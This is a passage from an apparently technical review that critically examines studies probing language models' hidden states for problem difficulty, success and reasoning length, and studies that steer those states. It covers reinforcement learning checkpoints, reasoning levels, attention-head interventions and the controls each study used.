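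They trained on the 8,890 problems in the MATH training set rated difficulty level 3 or higher. The run lasted 67 steps of 256 problems each, or about two passes through the data. They saved the model after every step and measured its accuracy on MATH500, limiting each answer to 3,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43. Picking the highest of 67 results inflates the peak a little, since accuracy on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points. That can't explain the whole 11.5-point rise.

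New probes were trained at each checkpoint on 500 AMC problems and 500 GSM8K problems. The scores therefore show how readable each kind of difficulty is at that checkpoint, but not whether the difficulty direction stays the same from one checkpoint to the next.

The AMC probes held steady or improved, particularly in the middle layers, but the GSM8K probes got worse in most early and middle layers, by up to 50%. Before training, the best GSM8K probe on this model had a correlation of 0.454, so a 50% drop leaves a correlation of at most 0.23. That drop is too large to be noise from a sample of 500 problems.

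Lugoloobi and Russell then tested whether accuracy is higher at checkpoints where a probe does better. Both quantities could change over training for unrelated reasons, so they first fitted a straight line to each against the training step and kept only the deviations. Regressing the accuracy deviations on the probe deviations gave a slope of $+6.66$ for AMC ($p < 0.001$) and $-0.63$ for GSM8K ($p = 0.022$). If accuracy is a fraction from 0 to 1, an AMC correlation 0.01 above its trend goes with accuracy 6.7 percentage points above its own trend, while the same deviation in the GSM8K correlation goes with accuracy 0.6 points below trend.

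They conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies a stable human difficulty signal, while difficulty estimates based on model performance become misaligned as models improve.

### What the experiment can support

The GSM8K labels record other models' failures, so the experiment doesn't test whether Qwen2.5-Math loses information about its own. Ding and colleagues collected the results behind those labels between March and May 2024, before the release of Qwen2.5. As Qwen2.5-Math improves, its hidden states could easily become worse at predicting those older models' failures while still predicting its own. To test this, Lugoloobi and Russell would have had to sample the model's answers again at each checkpoint and train a probe on its current success rate. That success rate is also the most relevant label for GRPO, which learns only from problems the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

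The choice of training data could also explain the contrast between AMC and GSM8K. The model was trained on competition problems, which resemble AMC much more than they resemble school word problems, so training may have strengthened the difficulty signal on AMC without helping on GSM8K. Some AMC problems may even have been in the training data, since Ding and colleagues mention a small overlap between their AMC subset and MATH. The Codeforces subset, which has human labels, would have been a useful control. If GRPO on mathematics also weakened the Codeforces probe, the type of label would be a poor explanation for the contrast.

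The regressions add less than they seem to, because subtracting a straight line doesn't remove a curved trend. For example, if accuracy at five checkpoints is 65, 71, 74, 75 and 75%, while a probe's score falls from 0.45 to 0.33, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.25, the deviations from each series' best-fit line have a correlation of exactly $-1$ because both series change quickly at first and then level off. Accuracy in the real run didn't follow a straight line, since it peaked at step 43 of 67. The opposite slopes could reflect only that one probe improved during training and the other got worse.

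The $p$-values also treat the checkpoints as independent, although each differs from the previous one by a single training step. When neighbouring values in both series have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ checkpoints carry about as much information as

$$n\,\frac{1-r^2}{1+r^2}$$

independent ones. With 67 checkpoints, a $p$-value of 0.022 corresponds to a correlation of about $-0.28$. If $r$ is 0.5, the run is worth about 40 independent checkpoints and the $p$-value rises to about 0.08. If $r$ is 0.8, it is worth about 15 and the $p$-value is about 0.3. The AMC result might survive this correction, as its $p$-value could be far below 0.001.

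Even if the AMC slope is accurate, it implies little amplification, because the model's entire gain of 11.5 points would correspond to a change of less than 0.02 in the probe's correlation.

There was also only one run, because Lugoloobi and Russell didn't have the memory to track several random seeds. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO too, but report only its training curves. Duan (2026) gives a better idea of how much another run might differ. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* compares ten public checkpoints that various groups trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning. For each of 249 problems that the original model rarely solved, Duan measured how much the success rate had risen. Differences between problems that all runs shared explained 36% of the variance in a single run's gains, sampling noise explained 7%, and the remaining 57% was specific to the run.

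Duan measured accuracy and didn't train difficulty probes, so probes might vary less between runs than accuracy did. But if two runs on the same model can improve on quite different problems, it would be risky to assume that their hidden states change in the same way. Which problems improved also depended on the model. Duan repeated the analysis on a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, and the average gains on the two models had a correlation of only 0.25 across the problems that both could sometimes solve.

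Duan also found that part of the improvement on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B comes from formatting. The original model often ends without marking a final answer, and reinforcement learning corrects this. The model tended to gain more on problems where it had omitted the marked answer more often ($\rho = 0.26$). Some of the rise from 64.7% to 76.2% may therefore be unrelated to how the model represents difficulty.

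Human-labelled difficulty stayed readable throughout one GRPO run. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes this plausible, though its probes read a different property, a state that the model has to track from its prompt. Over 2,400 steps of GRPO on programming, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's recall fell from 0.59 to 0.51, while probes refitted during training showed no trend. In a related Olmo model, probe accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.95 when the base model was trained on example responses, then barely changed through the later stages, including reinforcement learning. So what a probe can read and what the model does with it can change separately, and reinforcement learning may affect the first less than earlier training does.

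### Models with different post-training

Finished models allow a broader comparison, but their developers changed many things at once. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict the success of four versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the probes' AUROCs beside the Spearman correlations that Lugoloobi and Russell found for human difficulty in the same models.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Own success, MATH (AUROC) | Own success, GSM8K (AUROC) | Human difficulty, AMC (Spearman) | Human difficulty, Codeforces (Spearman) |
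|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.838 | 0.561 |
| Instruct | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.847 | 0.629 |
| Math-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.842 | 0.635 |
| R1-distilled | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.842 | 0.658 |

Instruction tuning makes the model's success easier to predict, and training on R1's reasoning appears to undo the gain. DeepSeek built the R1-distilled model from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B, so Math-Instruct is the closest comparison in the table. The R1-distilled model's AUROC is lower than Math-Instruct's by 0.11 on MATH and 0.13 on GSM8K. MATH has 5,000 test problems, which gives a standard error of about 0.01, too small for sampling error to explain the gap there. The probes predict human difficulty at least as well for the R1-distilled model, with identical scores on AMC and a slightly higher score on Codeforces.

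One possible reason is that the R1-distilled model makes different mistakes. It solves 91% of MATH by majority vote, compared with 83% for Math-Instruct, and its answers can use more than ten times as many tokens. A long solution gives the model more chances to correct an early error or make a new one, and both are hard to predict from the question. But a higher success rate doesn't always make failures unpredictable. GPT-OSS-20B solves 92% of MATH at its high reasoning level, and a probe predicts its success with an AUROC of 0.86.

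Reasoning training seems to make little difference to how well probes predict difficulty when the labels don't depend on the probed model. Gjølbye and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size and family. Four of the reasoning models were trained on R1's solutions and one on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, while the sixth, QwQ-32B, was also trained with reinforcement learning. All the probes predicted how difficult each problem was for a pool of 32 models. On programming problems, probes at the last prompt token explained nearly the same share of variance for both kinds of model, and the small differences went in both directions.

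During generation, the difficulty signal was weaker in the reasoning models on some tasks. On logic puzzles that ask whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, the best probes explained 16% to 33% of the variance in difficulty for the reasoning models and 36% to 50% for the others. This gap may not reflect a real loss, because Gjølbye and colleagues had first removed anything that answer length could predict. If reasoning models adjust their length to difficulty more closely, this correction removes more of their signal.

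Models specialised for code show how much depends on the choice of baseline. Lugoloobi and Russell's suggestion that specialised training disrupts the difficulty signal in larger models seems to hold for two coding agents, OpenHands and SWE-agent, whose 32-billion-parameter versions score below Qwen2.5-Instruct on Codeforces. But the developers of these agents started from Qwen's coding models, and the comparison looks different against those:

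| Parameters | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.629 | 0.667 | 0.668 | 0.588 |
| 32 billion | 0.720 | 0.656 | 0.669 | 0.657 |

Agent training barely changes the score in three of the four cases, but it lowers the smaller SWE-agent's score by 0.08. This is the only clear drop, and it occurs in a small model, the opposite of what Lugoloobi and Russell suggest.

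### One model at three reasoning levels

GPT-OSS-20B allows a cleaner comparison because its weights stay fixed. The user sets the reasoning level in the prompt, which changes how much the model writes before it answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained separate probes for each level. On AMC, the probes' correlation with the model's own success rate falls from 0.58 at low reasoning to 0.40 at high, as noted in the comparison of labels, probably in part because of ties. Probes predict human difficulty equally well at both levels.

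Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that more reasoning makes success harder to read from the activations. Their second piece of evidence is the AUROC for predicting whether a majority vote over five answers is correct. Averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, it falls from 0.78 to 0.70 to 0.64 as reasoning increases. They contrast this with a rise in accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but those accuracies are for MATH alone, where the AUROC doesn't fall.

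The table breaks the result down by dataset and adds AMC and LiveCodeBench, which aren't part of the average. The failure counts are estimates based on the model's accuracy. For LiveCodeBench, success means at least one of five programs works.

| Test set | Problems | Failures, low | Failures, high | AUROC, low | AUROC, medium | AUROC, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 670 | 400 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
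| AMC | 2,975 | 1,181 | 485 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 132 | 74 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| LiveCodeBench | 341 | 78 | 72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 18 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME. The average of MATH and GSM8K alone falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. At the high level, GPT-OSS solves 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so there are 56 pairs of one solved and one failed problem. The probe ordered 21 of those pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.375. Moving one of the two failed problems from the top of the probe's ranking to the bottom would have raised the AUROC by 0.5. A random ranking would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 about a third of the time.

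The regression on words shows the same drop on AIME, from 0.602 at low reasoning effort to 0.339 at high. It doesn't use hidden states, so a change in the model's activations can't be the cause. The two problems that GPT-OSS failed probably look easier than most of the others.

On GSM8K, the drop in score from low to high reasoning is about twice its standard error, so it may be real, but the score at high is slightly above that at medium. LiveCodeBench shows no clear trend, and the success rate there also hardly changes with the reasoning level.

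AMC provides much better evidence that success on its problems becomes harder to predict when GPT-OSS reasons for longer. The AUROC drops by 0.10, about seven times the standard error, on nearly 3,000 test problems, and it drops at both increases in reasoning effort.

A probe's score can fall because the outcomes being predicted have changed, even if the hidden states contain as much information as before. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a related effect in probes applied partway through a model's reasoning. Their average accuracy declines at later positions, but only because the problems with reasoning long enough to reach those positions are harder. Among problems of similar difficulty, accuracy hardly changes.

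For GPT-OSS, the mix of failures changes with the reasoning level. The probe's lower AUROC with more reasoning suggests that some of the remaining failures are slips on problems that look ordinary. If extra reasoning only let the model solve everything up to a higher difficulty, the remaining failures would be the hardest problems and should be easier to pick out. The regression on words, which doesn't use the model's activations, supports this. Its AUROC on AMC also falls, from 0.692 to 0.625, which is about two thirds of the probe's fall.

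A shortage of failures in the training data may also matter. GPT-OSS fails about 250 of the AMC training problems at low reasoning effort but only about 100 at high effort. On MATH, where the AUROC stays flat, the training data has about 480 failures at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues could check this by cutting the failures in the low-effort training data to 100.

Training a probe on hidden states from the low reasoning setting to predict success at the high setting could also separate the two explanations, without generating any new answers. If this probe does as well as one trained on hidden states from the high setting, the decline comes from the outcomes being harder to predict. If it does better, the high setting has made the information harder to read from the hidden states.

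### The recovery with a non-linear probe

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the success signal survives at the high level in a form that a weighted sum can't read. Their evidence is that a small neural network reaches an average AUROC of 0.76 there, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. This average includes AIME as well:

| Test set, high reasoning | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
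| MATH | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The network does worse than the linear probe on both of the larger test sets. The AMC scores can't be used to compare the two, because they are identical to three decimal places at every reasoning level, which looks like a copying error. (The network's MATH score at the medium level, printed as 0.25, also seems to be a mistake, because the reported average implies about 0.82.) The whole recovery therefore comes from AIME, where the network orders 48 of the 56 pairs correctly, compared with 21 for the linear probe.

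## Does steering along a difficulty direction change accuracy or effort?

A probe's score can't show whether the language model uses the information the probe reads. The model might compute a problem's difficulty only as a by-product of working out the topic, and never use it in anything it writes. Steering tests this by changing the hidden states along the difficulty direction and checking whether the answers change. In one experiment, pushing a small mathematics model towards "easy" raised its accuracy, perhaps mainly by repairing broken outputs. In another, scaling a few attention heads changed how much models wrote, but the controls give little reason to think that perceived difficulty was the cause.

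### How steering works

While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The later layers then work from $h'$ as if the earlier layers had produced it. With a difficulty direction, a positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "hard" and a negative one towards "easy".

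The researcher also has to choose which tokens to steer. Steering can be applied at every generated token or only at the last prompt token, in which case it affects later tokens only through attention. A steering strength of 3 means little unless we know how long $v$ is and how much activations normally vary along it. *COMPASS* (2026) scales $v$ to length 1 and multiplies it by the standard deviation of the activations along it, so a strength of 2 shifts the activations by two standard deviations.

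Steering along a probe's weights always changes that probe's prediction. In the earlier example of a two-entry probe, adding the weights once raises any prediction by 0.40. This is arithmetic and would happen even if the direction had no effect on the model's output, so evidence that steering changes accuracy or effort has to come from what the model writes.

Even a change in what the model writes can be hard to interpret, because a probe's weights may mix difficulty with something else. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is the difficulty plus some unrelated quantity $n$, and the second entry is $n$ alone. The best probe has weights $(1, -1)$, which cancel out $n$. But adding $(1, -1)$ to a hidden state raises the difficulty by 2 and lowers $n$ by 1. If the model then behaves differently, the change in $n$ might be the reason. Steering with the difference between the average hidden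 states of hard and easy problems would avoid this, because $n$ has the same average in both groups.

Adding any vector to the hidden state can disturb the output, so a steering experiment also needs a control, usually a random vector of the same length. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, so the random vector moves the hidden state just as far but hardly changes the predicted difficulty.

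Random directions sometimes change behaviour too. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steers an OLMo model towards or away from social events in stories. A random direction lowered the rate of such events by 7 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 8 at 32. The probe's direction had a much larger effect, 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions modestly improved results on 3 tasks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A gain in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the direction matters.

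### Steering a mathematics model towards "easy"

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the 500 problems of MATH500, using the weights of a difficulty probe as the direction and strengths from −3 to +3. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, with the largest gains at −3. It also produced shorter answers with more Python code. Steering towards "hard" made answers longer and lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, though accuracy on hard problems rose at +1.

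The size of the gain is unclear because Lugoloobi and Russell chart the accuracy at each steering strength without giving the figures. The same model solved 64.7% of MATH500 before training in their reinforcement learning experiment, so the unsteered accuracy here is probably close to that.

They conclude that the representation of difficulty may be functionally important for mathematical reasoning. They are also surprised that steering towards "hard" reduces performance. One might expect a model that represents a problem as harder to work more carefully and get more problems right.

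Their example suggests a simpler explanation, that steering at −3 keeps the model from getting stuck repeating itself. The problem asks how many positive numbers there can be if their sum is 96, their squares sum to 144 and their cubes sum to 216. Since $144^2 = 96 \times 216$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality forces all the numbers to be equal, so each is 1.5 and there are 64 of them. At a strength of −3, the model reaches 64 in 1,298 tokens. Without steering, and also at +3, it repeats the fragment "legitim" until it reaches the limit of 3,000 tokens.

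Lugoloobi and Russell describe this repetition as hallucination, a word that usually means stating something false. Here the unsteered model fails to produce an answer, rather than making a mathematical mistake or overestimating the difficulty. Steering may have raised accuracy largely by preventing this kind of failure.

Repairs like this would explain both the higher accuracy and the shorter answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of the unsteered answers get stuck in a loop and run to 3,000 tokens, while the rest average 700, for an overall average of 930. If steering stops the loop in half of the stuck answers, so that they also average 700 tokens, and half of those become correct, accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points and the average length falls to 815 tokens, even though the model solves the other 90% of problems exactly as before.

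The same reasoning applies to steering towards "hard". If it sends more answers into loops, the average length will rise and accuracy will fall, even without any extra reasoning. An answer that repeats "legitim" for 3,000 tokens contains no reasoning, though its length might look like effort.

We don't know how many answers were stuck, so repairs may explain all or only part of the gain. Repairs are a more plausible explanation because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a base model without instruction tuning, and Duan found that it often ends without marking a final answer. Instruction-tuned models should fail in these ways less often, so steering may help them less.

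Difficulty also doesn't easily explain the extra Python code, since easy problems don't need code more than hard ones do. Lugoloobi and Russell point out that their GRPO run produced more code too, and suggest that steering and training share a mechanism. Alternatively, the probe's weights may partly overlap with a direction for answer style. The model presumably saw many solutions with code in training, and switching to that style might be what keeps it from getting stuck in loops.

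Lugoloobi and Russell don't mention a random-direction control, which is especially important in this experiment. They seem to have used greedy decoding, as they did in the reinforcement learning run. A model that always picks the most probable token can repeat itself indefinitely, and almost any change to its hidden states might break the loop.

The best argument against the idea that any disturbance can free a stuck answer is that, in the example, steering at −3 helped but the model kept repeating itself at +3. So the direction probably matters, but not necessarily because it represents difficulty. A random direction would usually also work better with one sign than the other, and we would need to know how large that difference typically is.

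Repeating the experiment with about 20 random directions, each at strengths of −3 and +3, could settle much of this. The repeat would count how many answers reach the token limit and compare accuracy on the problems where the model finishes its answer both with and without steering. If the gain disappears on those problems, steering only repairs broken outputs. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses a scoring method that would suit this test. It pairs each steered answer with an unsteered one for the same problem and counts how many problems improve and how many get worse. It also chooses the settings on validation problems and tests them on others, whereas Lugoloobi and Russell seem to have compared all their strengths on the same 500 problems.

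They also leave out details needed to repeat the test, including which layer and tokens they steered and how they scaled the direction. They steered only one model and acknowledge that the effects may be specific to it. That model's difficulty probe is also among the weakest in their study, with the second-lowest AMC correlation of the 56 models (0.824).

### Scaling attention heads

Lee and colleagues instead changed how the model represents difficulty by strengthening some attention heads and weakening others. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel and add their results to the residual stream. The researchers chose heads that respond differently to easy and hard problems.

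To score a head, they set the output of every other head in the layer to zero and record what the remaining head $i$ contributes at the last prompt token. If this contribution is $z_i$ and the weights of the difficulty probe are $w$, the head's score is

$$s_i = \frac{z_i \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

They average the score over problems with a difficulty rating of 9 and over problems with a rating of 3, then subtract:

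$$\Delta_i = \bar{s}_i^{\,\text{hard}} - \bar{s}_i^{\,\text{easy}}$$

A head with a large positive $\Delta_i$ pushes the probe's prediction up more on hard problems than on easy ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the "hard" heads are heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 of the last layer, and the "easy" heads are heads 10 to 13. In DeepSeek's version of Qwen, heads 10 to 13 show the opposite pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows no clear pattern apart from one head.

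To make problems look harder to Qwen, Lee and colleagues multiplied the output of the hard heads by 2.0 and that of the easy heads by 0.1. To make problems look easier, they swapped the two factors. The probe's predictions shifted as intended at every difficulty level. These are its average predictions for four of the seven levels:

| Difficulty rating | No change | Made to look easier | Made to look harder |
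|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

These results don't show whether the model uses the difficulty signal, although Lee and colleagues describe them as causal evidence that the heads specialise in perceiving difficulty. The test is circular because they chose the heads for their effect on this probe's prediction, then used the same probe to measure the effect of changing them. For example, suppose the probe predicts a difficulty of 5.0, to which the hard heads contribute 0.8 and the easy heads −0.4. Doubling the hard heads' contribution adds 0.8, and cutting the easy heads' to a tenth adds 0.36, so the prediction rises to about 6.2. The real calculation is less exact because the layer's feed-forward network also responds to the change.

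The experiment is also limited because the heads are in the last layer, so no later layer can use the changed hidden state. The change can affect the answer only by changing which tokens the model picks. Intervening in a middle layer would be a better test, because the remaining layers could then respond to the apparent difficulty.

The length of the answers provides a less circular test. When Lee and colleagues made problems look harder, Qwen's answers became shorter at all five difficulty ratings they list:

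| Difficulty rating | Tokens, no change | Tokens, made to look harder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 809 | 692 | −14.5% |
| 3.5 | 971 | 848 | −12.7% |
| 4.0 | 1,108 | 938 | −15.3% |
| 4.5 | 1,009 | 980 | −2.9% |
| 5.0 | 1,060 | 1,015 | −4.2% |

They interpret this as the model giving up early, because some models also write less when a problem really is very hard. But these problems are at the easy end of the scale. The intervention raised the predicted difficulty of problems rated 3 from 2.7 to 3.8, slightly above the unsteered prediction for problems rated 4. Without the intervention, Qwen uses about 1,100 tokens on problems rated 4. If the intervention made problems rated 3 look like problems rated 4, the answers should have become longer, but they shrank to 692 tokens.

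The result also conflicts with the steering experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where steering towards "hard" made the answers longer. Both results could be correct, since the models and methods differ, but they can't both hold for models in general. Lee and colleagues also don't report whether the changed answers were right, so their experiment provides no evidence about accuracy.

### What the revised controls show

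The revised version of the study addresses the circularity by splitting the data into three parts. Lee and colleagues train a probe on one part, choose the heads with another, and measure the effect on the third with a new probe that wasn't used to choose them. As controls, they also scale a random set of heads and a set with activation sizes similar to those of the selected heads. The table shows how much each intervention changed the new probe's prediction.

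| Intended direction | Heads | Qwen | DeepSeek's model | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | selected | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Easier | similar size | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| Easier | random | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |
| Harder | selected | −0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| Harder | similar size | +0.064 | +0.833 | −0.030 |
| Harder | random | −0.139 | +0.039 | −0.082 |

On Qwen, the selected heads fail the test. Scaling them to make problems look easier lowers the predicted difficulty by 0.135, while scaling random heads lowers it by 0.370. Scaling the selected heads to make problems look harder also lowers the prediction slightly. With the original probe, the shifts for this model were −1.1 to −2.5 in the easier direction and +0.6 to +1.3 in the harder direction. If both experiments used the same scaling factors, nearly all of the original effect was specific to the probe used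 to choose the heads.

The results are better for the other two models, DeepSeek's and Llama, but only when steering towards "easier". There, the selected heads lower the predicted difficulty far more than either set of control heads. The evidence for steering towards "harder" is weaker. In DeepSeek's model, the control heads of similar size raise the prediction more than twice as much as the selected heads, and they raise it even when the intervention is meant to lower it. In Llama, the selected heads have almost no effect in the "harder" direction.

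Lee and colleagues summarise the controls as having "substantially weaker effects or even the opposite direction". This description is accurate for making problems look easier to DeepSeek's model and Llama, but not for Qwen, or for the heads of similar size that make problems look harder to DeepSeek's model. They claim a consistent shift only for DeepSeek's model and Llama, but Qwen is the model on which they first identified the heads and measured the original effect.

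They also compared answer lengths with and without each intervention. The table shows the difference in tokens between scaling the selected heads and each alternative, for the nine comparisons they list.

| Model | Intended direction | Against no change | Against random heads | Against heads of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | easier | −108 | −90 | −89 |
| Qwen | harder | not listed | not listed | +36 |
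| DeepSeek's model | easier | not listed | not listed | −49 |
| DeepSeek's model | harder | not listed | not listed | −101 |
| Llama | harder | +267 | +365 | +289 |

Most of these differences are too large to be chance. Even if Lee and colleagues ran all 18 possible comparisons and listed only the significant ones, eight of the nine listed differences would pass a strict correction, which requires a $p$-value below about 0.003. So the selected heads influence how much the models write.

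The effect on answer length has no consistent relationship with difficulty. Compared with scaling heads of similar size, making problems look harder lengthens Llama's answers but shortens those of DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's model also writes less when problems are supposed to look easier. Qwen's answers get shorter in the "easier" direction and slightly longer in the "harder" one. This is intuitive, but it reverses the original finding that Qwen's answers get shorter when problems look harder. The two Qwen results use different baselines, so they would be compatible if scaling heads of similar size shortened the answers more than scaling the selected heads did.

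Answer lengths also don't follow the predicted difficulty. The largest change in length, 267 extra tokens, occurs in Llama when the selected heads move the held-out probe's prediction by only 0.003. In Qwen, random heads lower the predicted difficulty more than the selected heads do, yet the selected heads shorten the answers by 90 more tokens. Lee and colleagues conclude that the heads influence generation and don't merely perturb the activations. The heads do seem to influence generation, but not necessarily by changing the model's representation of difficulty. Scaling heads in the last layer could, for example, directly change the probability of the token that ends the answer.

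Probes can also read difficulty equally well in two kinds of model whose hidden states relate to it differently during generation. Gjølbye and colleagues measure how direct a path the hidden states take during reasoning by dividing the distance between the path's two ends by its full length. On programming problems, after adjusting for answer length, they find that harder problems have more direct paths in the reasoning models (a median correlation of 0.41) but not in the ordinary instruction-tuned models (−0.04). Probes on the last prompt token don't show this difference. The comparison involves no steering, so it can't show whether either kind of model uses the signal that the probes read.

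### Detecting an error without correcting it

Work on factual errors raises the same doubt about whether a signal a probe can detect also controls the output. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones on 500 trivia questions, using seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They then took the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers and added it at the last prompt token, in the layer where the probe worked best, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

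This result is weaker evidence than it seems. At the pre-answer position, the probes' AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.66, so the directions barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Many of the models are also small and old, and GPT-2 Small answers only 13% of the questions correctly. Steering along a correctness direction cannot supply facts that a model never learned.

A correction rate of exactly zero is also suspicious. The accuracies imply about 2,400 wrong answers across the seven models, so more than 14,000 steered attempts. Almost any disturbance should correct a few answers by luck. Roy and colleagues found no corrections even when they sampled tokens at random. With random sampling, even an unsteered model would sometimes succeed on a second try. They don't report whether steering changed the answers at all, so the intervention may have been too weak or may not have worked as intended.

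*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested steering in Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token. Steering at zero strength reproduced the normal output exactly, and the effect grew with strength and lasted for about 32 tokens. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction for correct answers, including a probe's weights, the difference between averages and three small trained networks. None consistently raised the success rate on new questions. One of the trained networks had earned a higher reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

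These tests are small, so they can't rule out modest gains. In a related experiment, Kirin trained the model further to connect a fixed direction with correct answers. Adding the direction then changed the success rate on 90 new questions by +0.8 percentage points (95% interval −3.6 to +5.0). Kirin's best guess is that nothing in ordinary training connects the directions a researcher can steer along with the outcomes a probe predicts.

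Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested steering on a larger scale and found a partial effect. They inserted an error into a model's written reasoning and let it continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer, and probes on Gemma-2-9B's hidden states predicted which of these would happen with 75% accuracy. Steering along a single probe direction did not change the outcome type at any layer or strength, across 11,556 continuations. Steering along eight directions together changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error, but only at the highest strength.

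Steering can also change behaviour greatly without improving accuracy. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) studies how models respond when a user challenges their answer. Without steering, Qwen3-4B abandoned a right answer 6.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 13.8% of the time. Steering it towards keeping its answer lowered these rates to 0% and 1.5%, but accuracy stayed the same. Random directions had no systematic effect on this model, so the effect was specific to the learned direction. That direction changed how often the model changed its answer without making it better at recognising when it should. On OLMo-2 7B, the learned direction had no more effect than a random one.

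One option is to steer only when a probe predicts that it will help. *Room to Reconsider* used a probe with an AUROC of up to 0.81 to predict whether the model's first answer was right, and steered only when the probe predicted that it was. The best gain was 0.4 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B. These small gains suggest that a probe used to decide when to steer would have to be very accurate. Lugoloobi and Russell propose a similar method for difficulty, with a steering strength that adapts during generation.

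Other studies report that directions found by reading activations do control the output. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports this for a direction that helps DeepSeek's version of Qwen reason more efficiently, which is a different aim from solving more problems. *COMPASS* comes closer to showing a gain in ability. It considers problems that a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. For each attention head, the direction is the difference between the average activations on problems the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. Steering only a few heads along these directions often turns wrong answers into right ones.

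The difference may be that models answering directly have unused abilities that steering can bring out. A model that gets a problem wrong when it has to answer at once may be able to solve it with a few lines of working. The same could be true of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which could find the 64 numbers once it stopped repeating "legitim". If so, steering towards "easy" should help most on problems that the unsteered model sometimes solves, and hardly at all on those it never solves.

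## Do models set the length of their reasoning before they begin?

A probe can also learn to predict how many tokens a model will write. Its weights then give a length direction, which may differ from the difficulty direction. Models usually write more on harder problems, so length and difficulty labels tend to be correlated. But counting to 300, for example, takes far more tokens than counting to 30 and is hardly more difficult.

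Probes can predict reasoning length moderately well from the prompt, so the activations contain something related to length before the model starts reasoning. But the prompt doesn't fix the length, because the same prompt can produce answers of quite different lengths. The largest steering effects come from a direction fitted to difficulty levels, so they don't show that models store a separate plan for length.

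### Predicting the number of tokens

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained length probes on five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions, and the fifth is QwQ-32B. The probes read the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning. The researchers fitted them with lasso regression on nine tenths of the MATH problems and tested them on the rest. Lasso resembles ridge regression but penalises the absolute sizes of the weights, which sets many of them to zero.

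The correlation between predicted and actual numbers of reasoning tokens exceeded 0.8 across models and reached 0.84 in the highlighted example. Predictions improved in deeper layers. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan how much to reason, but their main results include no text-only baseline. A probe that only detected a problem's topic might also predict reasoning length fairly well.

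Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, provide better comparisons, though mostly for ordinary instruction-tuned models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, they also sampled ten new answers to each test problem to see how much length varies by chance:

| Prediction of the answer's length | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Same length for every problem (the median) | 58.7 |
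| Regression on the problem's words and length | 50.5 |
| Linear probe at the last prompt token | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other answers to the same problem | 34.8 |

The last row is roughly the best that any predictor could do from the prompt alone. Even a predictor that good would be off by 30 to 35 tokens on average, more than half the error of the constant guess. The probe achieves about 69% of the possible improvement over the constant guess, and the words of the problem account for about half of the probe's improvement.

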